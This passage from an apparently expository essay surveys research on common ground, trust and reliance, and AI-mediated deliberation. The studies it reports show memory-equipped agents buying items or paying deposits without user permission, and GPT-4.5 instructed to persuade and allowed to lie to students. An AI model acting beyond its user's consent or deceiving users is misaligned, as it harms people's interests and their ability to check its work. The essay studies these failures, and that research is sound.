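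Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of being able to build common ground, but their follow-up tests make this less certain. With reasoning switched on, pairs of GPT-5.2 models stayed between 83% and 100% accuracy in every round and ended at 92% or higher. Zeng and colleagues count this as a failure because accuracy did not rise steadily, but a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has little room to improve. These pairs remained wordy, and there were at most two runs of each setting, none of them with people. Final accuracy was lower, between 8% and 63%, when GPT-5.2 was paired with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. Zeng and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which partners got feedback after every choice. Human pairs and model pairs both improved, while pairs of one person and one model did poorly. Models may therefore be able to develop conventions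 with each other that don't carry over to people.

High accuracy doesn't prove that partners have common ground either. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan et al., 2025) tested pairs of identical models on a game in which partners work out which photographs they have in common. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, not far below the human average of 16.6. But it did much better when both players had the same correct answers, because it tended to go along with its partner's guesses. Human scores hardly depended on whether the players' correct answers matched.

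### Tracking what was agreed

Information in the common ground should be available later. Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frame of Reference* of an "illusion of grounding", in which a system acknowledges something convincingly but can't use it afterwards. They wrote 400 questions about recorded dialogues, such as what color the sofa was in the room with the TV, when several rooms had sofas. Small open models given the entire dialogue mostly got fewer than half right. They usually did worse when given a summary instead, often because the summary lost the relations between things.

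An agent that remembers what was said can still lose track of what was agreed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tests this in personal agents, which can send messages or buy things for a user. In one of its 160 scenarios, an agent proposes to accept invitations from then on whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version, the user agrees. In another, the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user for birthday drinks. The agent should accept without asking in the first version and check with the user in the second.

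The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly. If *s* is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, the score over *N* pairs is

Sensitivity = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*(accepted) × *s*(ignored)

An agent that always acts scores 0 for sensitivity, and so does one that always asks. An agent that chose between acting and asking by coin toss would average 0.25 if its actions were always correct. Chen and colleagues tested four small 2026 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash, with several memory systems, and sensitivity ranged from 0.00 to 0.23. With the same model, the memory system MemOS scored 0.75 on a standard test of whether an agent keeps up with changing facts, but 0.11 for sensitivity.

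Some of the errors arise when the system writes its memories. An assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user instead asked when their passport expired. The memory system recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought one without asking. In two complete personal agents, 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals that remained in memory were stored as facts about the user or as confirmed information. But better storage alone would not be enough, because sensitivity was at most 0.14 when the models could read the full conversation history.

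Storing more in memory can even increase *false common ground*, the share of ignored proposals that an agent carries out anyway. When the text of the assistant's proposals was added to memory, this share rose in all eight reported combinations of model and memory system, for example from 26% to 53% for Qwen with a system called Mem0. In one scenario, three models had asked before paying a non-refundable $95 campsite deposit, but booked the campsite once the old proposal was in memory. Adding a note on whether the user had accepted the proposal lowered the share for Qwen with Mem0 to 29%.

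Chen and colleagues propose fixing this with a "Grounding Layer" that works with existing models. It keeps a ledger of each proposal, who made it, whether the user accepted it and in what circumstances it applies. Before any consequential action, it checks the ledger against fixed rules and, if necessary, the original dialogue. With the full history available, sensitivity rose from 0.13 to 0.49 for Qwen and from 0.06 to 0.56 for DeepSeek-Flash. It's unclear how much the ledger itself contributes, because removing it while keeping the rules and the access to the dialogue made DeepSeek-Flash do significantly worse but not Qwen.

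The ledger is much like the record that Traum's programs kept, except that acceptance there only meant showing that one had understood. The user with the grass stains may have understood the proposal, but the agent still lacks permission. Requiring permission is stricter, and probably right before an agent spends someone's money. It also makes the benchmark easier to score than real conversations. In real ChatGPT logs, users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if the matter were settled, and ignored another 24%. The agents in the study treated implicit acceptance and no response much alike.

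### Whether grounding acts show common ground

A clarifying question from a person is good evidence that they are trying to understand, because people seldom ask one for any other reason, but a model can learn to produce the same words from examples. Poelitz and colleagues point out that a model may also repeat its partner's expressions, a classic sign of common ground, because of a general tendency to repeat text.

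Grounding acts can still be useful. If a model asks which Portland the user means, the answer improves the forecast regardless of what happens inside the model. CollabLLM's users saved time because its questions collected such information. But grounding acts also give the other person evidence of being understood, so a model can mislead people about whether it has understood them without saying anything false.

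Zheng, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Is That Clear?* (November 2026) with 180 people and six everyday decisions. Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions. The assistant followed their answers, but in two out of three tasks its recommendation broke a requirement stated at the start. In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asks whether they want to install it themselves or hire someone. The recommendation could follow the user's answer and still miss the deadline.

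People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, including when it contained an error. They were more likely to miss an error if it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. Their general trust in the assistant did not change. Because the questions also made the recommendations more personal, the experiment can't separate the effects of being asked and of getting a tailored answer. Real assistants also ask questions and tailor their answers, so the risk is realistic whichever one causes it.

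These participants seem to have checked less because the exchange had met their grounding criterion. The assistant's questions were evidence that it had registered a preference, but participants apparently inferred that it had registered everything else too.

Counting acts therefore can't establish that common ground exists, and GPT-4.1's copied guesses show that task success alone can't either. Chen and colleagues' matched histories provide better evidence. If two conversations differ only in whether the user agreed, and the agent's later behavior differs appropriately, that behavior must depend on what the agent and user established. This still doesn't show mutual belief, which is hard to show in people too.

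### The four questions for chat models

The newer measures keep different parts of the theory. Counts of grounding acts capture the acts but not their purpose. CollabLLM's reward keeps the idea of joint effort. The Grounding Layer keeps acceptance, as well as a crude version of the grounding criterion, since it checks only consequential actions. None of these measures represents what each party believes the other believes.

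The joint tasks and matched histories are the more valid measures, but they are slow to build and cover narrow situations. Their results also go out of date quickly. The strongest models tested were the leading ones of late 2025, and the personal-agent study used small models, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The difference between an accepted proposal and an ignored one will still matter for better models, because they can do more when they wrongly assume they have permission.

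Optimization has had opposite effects depending on the target. Prompting GPT-3.5 to perform more grounding acts produced too many questions, while rewarding the outcome of the conversation made a model somewhat better at distinguishing clear requests from ambiguous ones. But the outcome reward includes a rating of engagement, which is a weakness. Zheng and colleagues' participants were most satisfied in the condition where they caught fewer errors, so training on satisfaction could make users less careful.

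Zheng and colleagues note that assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic now ask clarifying questions before some tasks. The memory systems that Chen and colleagues tested, also built for practical use, store what was said but do not reliably record whether the user agreed to it.

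## Trust and its measurement as reliance

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants checked an assistant's recommendations less after answering its questions, but they did not report trusting it more. Questionnaires and behavioral observation are both common in research on AI, but they measure different things. A researcher who used only a questionnaire would have missed the change in this experiment, and one who observed only behavior might have concluded that trust had risen.

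### Willingness to be vulnerable

In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness depends on how the truster judges the other party's *ability* to do the job, *benevolence* toward the truster, and *integrity* in keeping to principles the truster accepts. These judgments can differ, as when a homeowner thinks a builder is skilled and honest but indifferent to the homeowner's interests. Trust in this sense is distinct from acting on it, because people take the risk only if their trust outweighs the danger they see.

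Sociologists pay more attention to the relationship and the institutions behind it. People hand their savings to bank clerks they have never met because auditors, courts and deposit insurance protect the money. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) applies this to software that scores defendants, and argues that a legitimate system gives people a rational basis for trust and a meaningful ability to exercise distrust, by questioning decisions and having them reviewed. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) notes that a machine's output can also acquire authority through delegation and organizational rules, even if the machine has no human understanding of its role.

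Trust is an attitude, trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, and reliance is behavior. Suppose a hospital has an accurate program for checking drug doses. A new pharmacist distrusts it because her last hospital had a bad one, but she follows it anyway because overriding it takes a form and a phone call. Then an update introduces an error that makes the program untrustworthy, but her attitude and behavior stay the same. Anyone who measured trust by how often she followed the program would record high trust throughout.

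### Trust scores for software

Computer scientists first formalized trust for software agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf and must choose which other programs to deal with. Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis represented an agent's trust as a number from −1 up to, but not including, +1. An agent compares its trust in a partner for a particular job with a threshold:

trust for this job = utility × importance × general trust in the partner

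threshold = importance × perceived risk / (perceived competence + general trust)

In Marsh's model, a utility of 0.9, an importance of 0.8 and a general trust of 0.7 give a trust of 0.50 for the job. If perceived competence is 0.6 and perceived risk is 0.5, the threshold for cooperating is 0.31 and the agent cooperates. If the risk rises to 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.55 and the agent refuses, although it trusts its partner as much as before. The model keeps trusting separate from acting, as Mayer and colleagues did. It has a term for ability but none for benevolence or integrity, and someone still has to decide how to set the value for general trust.

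Reputation systems take such numbers from past dealings. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar and colleagues published in 2003, was meant for networks in which people download files from strangers. Each member subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other member, counts negative totals as zero, and scales the results to add up to 1. Call member *i*'s resulting score for member *j* *c*(*i*, *j*). The system then updates everyone's overall score *t* repeatedly:

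new *t*(*j*) = sum over all *i* of *c*(*i*, *j*) × *t*(*i*)

The opinions of well-regarded members therefore count for more. Suppose A gives B a trust score of 0.8 and C a score of 0.2, and B gives A a score of 1. C and D are cheats who give each other scores of 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After one update | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| After three updates | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
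| Final scores if A is trusted in advance | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

C once gave A a good file, so some of A's trust goes to the cheats in every round and none comes back. If the updates continue, C and D end up with all the trust. EigenTrust prevents this by reserving part of the total for members whom the operators trust in advance, such as the network's founders. Reserving 20% for A leaves the cheats with a third, as the last row shows. The operators therefore have to supply, as an input to the formula, the institution that sociologists would look for.

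### Calibrated trust in automation

Engineers who studied autopilots and industrial control rooms had a different problem, because operators sometimes trusted a machine too much and sometimes too little. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See described trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. In their account, trust is based on the machine's performance, process and purpose, which roughly correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence. The goal was *calibration*, a match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. More trust is not always better, because too much leads to misuse and too little to disuse.

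Researchers usually measure trust as an attitude with questionnaires. The Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory asks people to rate a source between opposites such as "competent" and "incompetent" or "considerate" and "inconsiderate", and gives scores for expertise, integrity and benevolence. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related items, of 0.82 to 0.91 for the three scores. Those values indicate good reliability, but they don't establish what "considerate" means when the source is a program.

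Behavioral measures of trust are rarer in some fields. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on humanlike agents, counted 46 studies that used only self-reports and seven that included behavior. In five of the seven, people responded to hypothetical scenarios or static depictions of an agent and never interacted with one. Surveys of the public also use self-reports. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat on topics such as health and elections. Regular use was the strongest predictor of trust, but it is hard to tell from a survey whether people use these models because they trust them or the reverse.

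Counting how often people follow advice doesn't measure calibration either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In most of them, participants answer a question, see the advice and then answer again, which allows two measures. *Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which people correct a wrong first answer when the advice is right. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which they keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong.

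Suppose two people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, with advice that is right on 80 of them. Without the advice, each would get 60 right, including 12 of the 20 on which the advice is wrong. Following the advice can therefore correct up to 32 of each person's mistakes and spoil up to 12 of their right answers.

| | Follows all advice | Judges case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected | 32 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
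| Right answers kept | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Final score | 80 | 81 |

Their final scores are almost equal, but only the second person can tell good advice from bad. Researchers don't yet agree on the definitions. If someone's wrong first answer matches the wrong advice, the older approach counts this as over-reliance, while the newer one leaves it out because the advice didn't change the answer. Ten of the reviewed studies used each approach and two used a different one, so over-reliance rates from different studies may not be comparable.

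### Stated trust and actual reliance

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from an assistant's track record. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model argue for the right answer always, never or, in some experiments, half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table gives the share of students who then adopted its answer.

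| | Assistant right in all four earlier conversations | Assistant wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, feedback after each conversation | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

In the first experiment, the students whose assistant had been wrong all four times knew it was bad. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% had just followed it. The students were unsure of their own answers, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. Without feedback, students still rated the assistant with the bad record as wrong more often than the one with the good record, but relied on both equally.

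The model was also told to persuade and allowed to lie, so these rates are probably higher than they would be with ordinary assistants. The effect of feedback doesn't require trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, either. When a bare hint replaced the conversation, confident students with feedback followed a previously accurate assistant 25% of the time and a previously inaccurate one 6% of the time. They may simply have learned how accurate the assistant was, as people do with a barometer.

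Trust and reliance can also differ in ordinary life. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to approaching an expert. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's impressions of their own use with their chat records and found that they underestimated how often they relied on language models for subjective personal questions.

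Questionnaires still have some use. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a trust scale were more likely to follow the AI's advice. They also used the underlying evidence less, though trust scores explained only about 8% of the variation in evidence use. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Attitudes do affect behavior, but too weakly for a measure of one to replace a measure of the other.

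### Explanations and sources

Developers often add explanations so that users can judge an answer for themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with the help of a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies with GPT-4o and made half of them wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

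| Added to the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, participants rated the justification at 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. An explanation helped them notice an error mainly when it contradicted itself, as when Theta answered yes to the Brazil question but gave population figures that implied about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

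Sources worked better, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The sources in this study were real and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites other research in which citations increased trust even though they supported the answer poorly.

How much over-reliance matters depends on how often the advice is wrong. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and these figures imply that people were right 53% of the time with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right more often with explanations (72%) than with sources (69%). They would still have followed most of the wrong answers, which is a serious problem if one of them concerns a drug dose. Raees and Papangelis found that making people think before accepting advice, or offering a second opinion, improved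 appropriate reliance in some studies, but showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect.

### Trustworthy AI as a list and as a contract

Policy documents usually use the term "trustworthy AI". *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) defines trustworthy systems as ones whose properties justify people's trust. It examines 32 policy frameworks and proposes four such properties: fairness, explainability, auditability, and safety and security. Engineers can build systems with these properties, but the properties fit some of the frameworks' goals badly. One common goal is human control, which includes the right to opt out or have a person review a decision. The paper's closest match for this goal is explainability, but an explanation may help someone decide whether to opt out without giving them a way to do it.

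A list of properties also doesn't specify who is trusting the system, or with what. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by treating trust as belief that a model will keep a contract, which can be any explicit or implicit commitment about what the model will do. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model for that contract if they believe it is trustworthy and accept vulnerability to its actions. If nothing is at stake for them, they are not trusting the model, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

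Trust is *warranted* if the model's capability causes it. Someone who trusts a medical program because of its polished screens has unwarranted trust, even if the program is good. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The experiments by Jones and colleagues come close to this test, but measure reliance instead of trust. With feedback, confident students followed the assistant with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record, so much of their reliance was warranted. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference.

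The contract keeps vulnerability, which most other formal versions drop, but omits benevolence. Jacovi and colleagues argue that AI has no real intent and that trust in its developer is trust between people, which they leave for later work. *Trust in AI* (2022) extends the formalization by scoring a model on the subjective likelihood that it will keep a given contract. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) cautions that believing in a contract doesn't make trust appropriate, since the belief may be unrelated to the model's trustworthiness.

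### Institutional trust as a single number

Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, simulated a charity that distributes goods such as cook stoves to 15 households over 25 rounds. A program learns by trial and reward how much to offer each household. Each household's trust in the charity is a number from 0 to 1, which is also its probability of accepting what the charity offers. After each round, trust changes as follows:

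influence = 0.8 × benefit + 0.2 × fairness

new trust = 0.5 × influence + 0.5 × old trust

Benefit is the average quality of the services a household has received. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) for the household and its neighbors.

Suppose the charity divides its whole budget of 1 equally and every household always accepts. Each household gets a benefit of 0.067 and sees perfect fairness, so influence is 0.8 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25. A household that starts with a trust of 0.8 drops to 0.53 after one round and settles at 0.25. If the charity instead gives each household a tenth as much, trust settles at 0.21, so under this rule a charity that gives everyone very little ends up almost as trusted as one that gives away its whole budget.

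Balepur and colleagues raise the formalism trap themselves, and reply that they are only trying to formalize institutional trust in a way that serves their purpose, not to define all of it. Whether a partial definition is enough depends on that purpose. One way to check is to rename the number "probability of acceptance" and see whether the purpose needs any meaning that the new name leaves out. If the aim is to forecast how many stoves people will accept, it doesn't, so a partial definition would be enough. The rule would still need testing in real communities, because all the data are simulated.

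The researchers also draw conclusions about which policies build trust and which harm communities, and the reply is too weak to support those conclusions. A family that badly needs a stove may accept one from a charity it distrusts, and the model would count this as trust. It would count a refusal as distrust, even if the family trusts the charity and refused because it already has a stove. In the model, the charity also cannot regain trust by apologizing or hearing complaints.

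This affects what the program learns. When the charity cared equally about saving resources and serving people, and initial trust was low, knowing each household's trust helped the charity meet its own goals but did not make the outcome fairer or increase trust. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the program stopped serving households with low trust. Skipping them makes sense if the number only predicts who will refuse, but if it stands for trust, they may be the households the charity most needs to win over.

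### Trust and reliance on the four questions

The formal versions mostly keep ability. Marsh's model also keeps risk, and the contract keeps vulnerability, but benevolence has almost disappeared outside the questionnaires. People still need to judge benevolence. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students had an assistant that was wrong in all four earlier conversations. These students rated how likely it was that the assistant was making mistakes and how likely it was that it had instructions to mislead them. They found the two about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the assistant did have instructions to mislead them.

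Reliance is a poor measure of trust, as the examples of the pharmacist and the family that needs a stove show. *Calibrated* reliance may have survived formalization where trust did not. It keeps the main idea of Lee and See's theory, that people should depend on a machine as much as its abilities justify, and researchers can check it case by case against the right answer. Calibrated reliance works less well as a measure for moral or personal advice, because there may be no single right answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes.

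Simple trust scores are easy to exploit, as the two cheats in the EigenTrust example showed. A developer could maximize agreement by adding persuasive explanations to every piece of advice. The paired measures of calibrated reliance offer some protection, because a design that makes people accept all advice improves one measure and worsens the other. None of these studies trained a model on the paired measures, so it is unknown how well that protection would hold.

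"Trustworthy" has become a standard term in AI policy, while calibrated reliance is still mainly a research measure. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and seven used simulated AI. Researchers have also begun to apply the idea to models' own reliance on imperfect partners, as in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026). For people, the main obstacle to calibrating reliance is a lack of feedback. The students in Jones and colleagues' study adjusted their reliance only when they were told the right answer, and people who ask an assistant about their diet or career may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

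## Deliberation and machine-written group statements

Researchers can check whether someone relied on an AI system correctly only if the question has a right answer. Whether to lower the voting age to 16 has no answer that everyone would accept, so the losing side needs some other reason to accept the decision. Some political theorists find that reason in *deliberation*, a discussion in which people treat each other as equals, exchange reasons and may change their minds. Computer scientists have built systems that write joint statements for a group or look for agreement between opposing camps. They also use "deliberation" for methods that involve no citizens.

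### Reasons among equals

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished two ways of getting other people to cooperate. In *strategic* action, a speaker uses whatever works, including threats and flattery. In *communicative* action, the speaker tries to reach an understanding and owes reasons to anyone who challenges what they say. A listener can question whether a claim is true, whether a demand is right, or whether the speaker is sincere. Under ideal conditions, only the better argument would persuade anyone. Honneth (2026), in *The Normative Individuality of the Other*, says this requires participants to be sincere, have an egalitarian attitude and be able to take other people's perspectives.

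Later theorists made this an account of democratic legitimacy. In Joshua Cohen's definition, quoted by Peter in *Deliberative Democracy*, citizens justify their shared institutions through "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". A majority vote may still be needed, but its authority depends on the discussion before it. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson add that decisions bind people for now and stay open to challenge. Cohen also sets conditions on power, arguing in a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) that people who lose little by walking away are unlikely to accept the discipline of joint reasoning. His example is a firm that discusses labor standards with its workers when it could easily move its investment elsewhere.

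Theorists disagree about whether deliberation should aim at consensus. Habermas wrote in the 1980s that reaching understanding is the inherent purpose of speech, and many readers concluded that agreement was the goal. Palomo Hernández reports in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that by 2022 Habermas was calling consensus unattainable and asking only that participants be open to it.

### How social scientists measured it

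In 2003 Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index, which they based on Habermas's theory and tried out on a debate in the British House of Commons. Coders read each speech that makes a demand and score it on several scales:

| Scale | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Others interrupt the speaker | The speaker can finish |
| Level of justification | A demand with no reason | At least two complete arguments |
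| Content of justification | An appeal to one group's interests | An appeal to the common good |
| Respect | The speaker ignores or belittles counterarguments | The speaker values them |
| Constructive politics | The speaker repeats a fixed position | The speaker proposes a compromise |

"Lower the voting age, because sixteen-year-olds pay tax" gets a low score for justification because it gives a reason without linking it to the demand. The argument is complete if the speaker adds that taxpayers should have a say in how the government spends their taxes. The index leaves out sincerity because coders can't observe it. It also can't show whether a speech persuaded anyone.

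James Fishkin's *deliberative polls* measure participants' opinions rather than their speeches. Organizers survey a representative sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and put questions to experts, then survey them again. Participants fill in the final survey privately and don't have to agree on anything. A recent poll in six countries, described in *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, took about ten hours and used software to manage the speaking queue in groups of eight to ten. The organizers also surveyed a control group that did not deliberate, to separate the effect of the event from the effect of changes in the news. When Fishkin's team brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend in 2019, Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them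 most. These polls can show that opinions changed, but not whether good arguments caused the change.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind built to replace the human mediator and tested with 5,734 British participants. In the paper, "common ground" means a position that all members of a group can accept. This is looser than Clark's sense of the term because nobody checks that the members have understood each other.

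Groups of about five people spend roughly 15 minutes on a question:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate group statements based on these opinions.
3. A reward model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
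5. The system repeats this to produce several statements. Participants rank them and privately write critiques of the top one.
6. The system writes and selects revised statements using the critiques, and participants rank those too.

The voting rule favors compromises. Suppose a group has three candidate statements on the voting age: lower it to 16 (A), lower it for local elections only (B), or leave it at 18 (C).

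| Predicted ranking | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 2 |
| C, then B, then A | 2 |
| B, then A, then C | 1 |

Only one of the five people would put B first, but three prefer B to A and three prefer B to C. When a statement beats every other one head-to-head like this, the Schulze method always picks it.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the analysis controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The human mediators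 were trained and promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The test also left out the critique phase, so it compared only first drafts.

The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might favor the revised version because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the system ignored some critiques. Participants ranked statements that used their critiques above those that didn't. Revision also gave minorities more influence. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and in an analysis of the text, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

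The final test was a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for an easier asylum policy rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. These analyses were exploratory, and the evidence for three of the five shifts was marginal.

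### People who never address one another

Participants write to the system and never to each other. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that automated consensus-finding of this kind can't reasonably count as deliberation, and that the study should have measured whether participants came to respect and trust each other. Palomo Hernández points out that each person intervenes only four times, twice to write and twice to rate statements. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) calls this "deliberation without citizens".

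In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the developers reply that mediators of ordinary disputes also meet the parties separately, and that people may be more honest when they don't have to face their opponents. In surveys, participants said they had learned about other viewpoints and usually felt they had influenced the result. The developers accept that the method may not build trust or empathy. They consider it an open question whether a good proposal requires those things, or whether people need them to accept and carry it out.

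This answers the complaint about privacy better than the one about reasons. If someone objects that sixteen-year-olds are easily influenced, no other participant has to answer. The system may include the objection in the next draft, or it may use a vaguer sentence that wins more support. But a group statement can set out both what the members agree on and where they still differ, and people may endorse it because it describes the dispute fairly. The critics therefore go too far when they say that the process can't end in disagreement.

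In April 2025, Habermas told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for publicity (*Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"*, 2025). DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for future projects or services. Oleart and Palomo Hernández report that the system has only been used in experiments and that its designers say they don't plan to use it publicly. Recruiting participants might also be difficult. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI.

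### Acceptable wording and changed minds

In the voting-age example, a majority prefers B to each alternative although nobody has changed their mind. Participants chose the Habermas Machine's statements over other people's and its revised versions over the originals, which is good evidence that it finds acceptable wording.

Participants' views also appear to have changed. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average after deliberation. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. But participants reported moving toward the group's opinion in only 30% of rounds, and reported no change in 60%. In 67% of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better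 than their own original text. So in at least a quarter of rounds, participants preferred the group's wording while reporting no change in their view.

It's harder to establish that reasons caused the shifts. A person who reads a group statement learns both its arguments and what the group seems to think, and either could change their answer. People who saw more statements leaning toward the majority were no more likely to move that way, which makes simple repetition an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out conformity. The researchers also had 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any mediation, and agreement did not rise. These people could not reply to each other, so the study never compared the machine with an ordinary discussion, although the article's summary describes them as directly exchanging views. Views also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement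 won, which suggests that the mediation matters more than the AI.

In ordinary deliberation, too, it is hard to tell what changed people's minds. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest, and reported in 2003 that the jurors' attitudes changed mostly while they were taking in information, before the formal discussion. The finding comes from one small jury, but it weakens the assumption that people must argue face to face to change their minds.

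Better evidence for the effect of reasons comes from conversations between one person and a chatbot. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. In follow-up work, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade without using facts. Reasons therefore mattered, but the exchange was one-sided because the model was instructed to persuade and only the person had a belief to reconsider.

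*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the opposite pattern to the Habermas Machine. An AI assistant suggested ways to rephrase messages while two people argued online about a divisive issue. People whose partners had the assistant rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let their opponents speak in public. Policy positions did not change. Judged only by movement toward agreement, the assistant failed, but a deliberative democrat might value this result more than a compromise text.

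### Looking for agreement across divides

Another group of systems doesn't try to change anyone's mind. They search for statements that people in opposing camps already accept.

**Polis** is an open-source website where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to statements, which removes most opportunities for trolling. The software groups people who vote alike, then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, with a small correction for groups with few votes. With two groups, a statement with 95% agreement in one and 20% in the other scores about 0.19, while a statement with 70% agreement in both scores 0.49. The second statement ranks higher even if the group that prefers the first is much larger.

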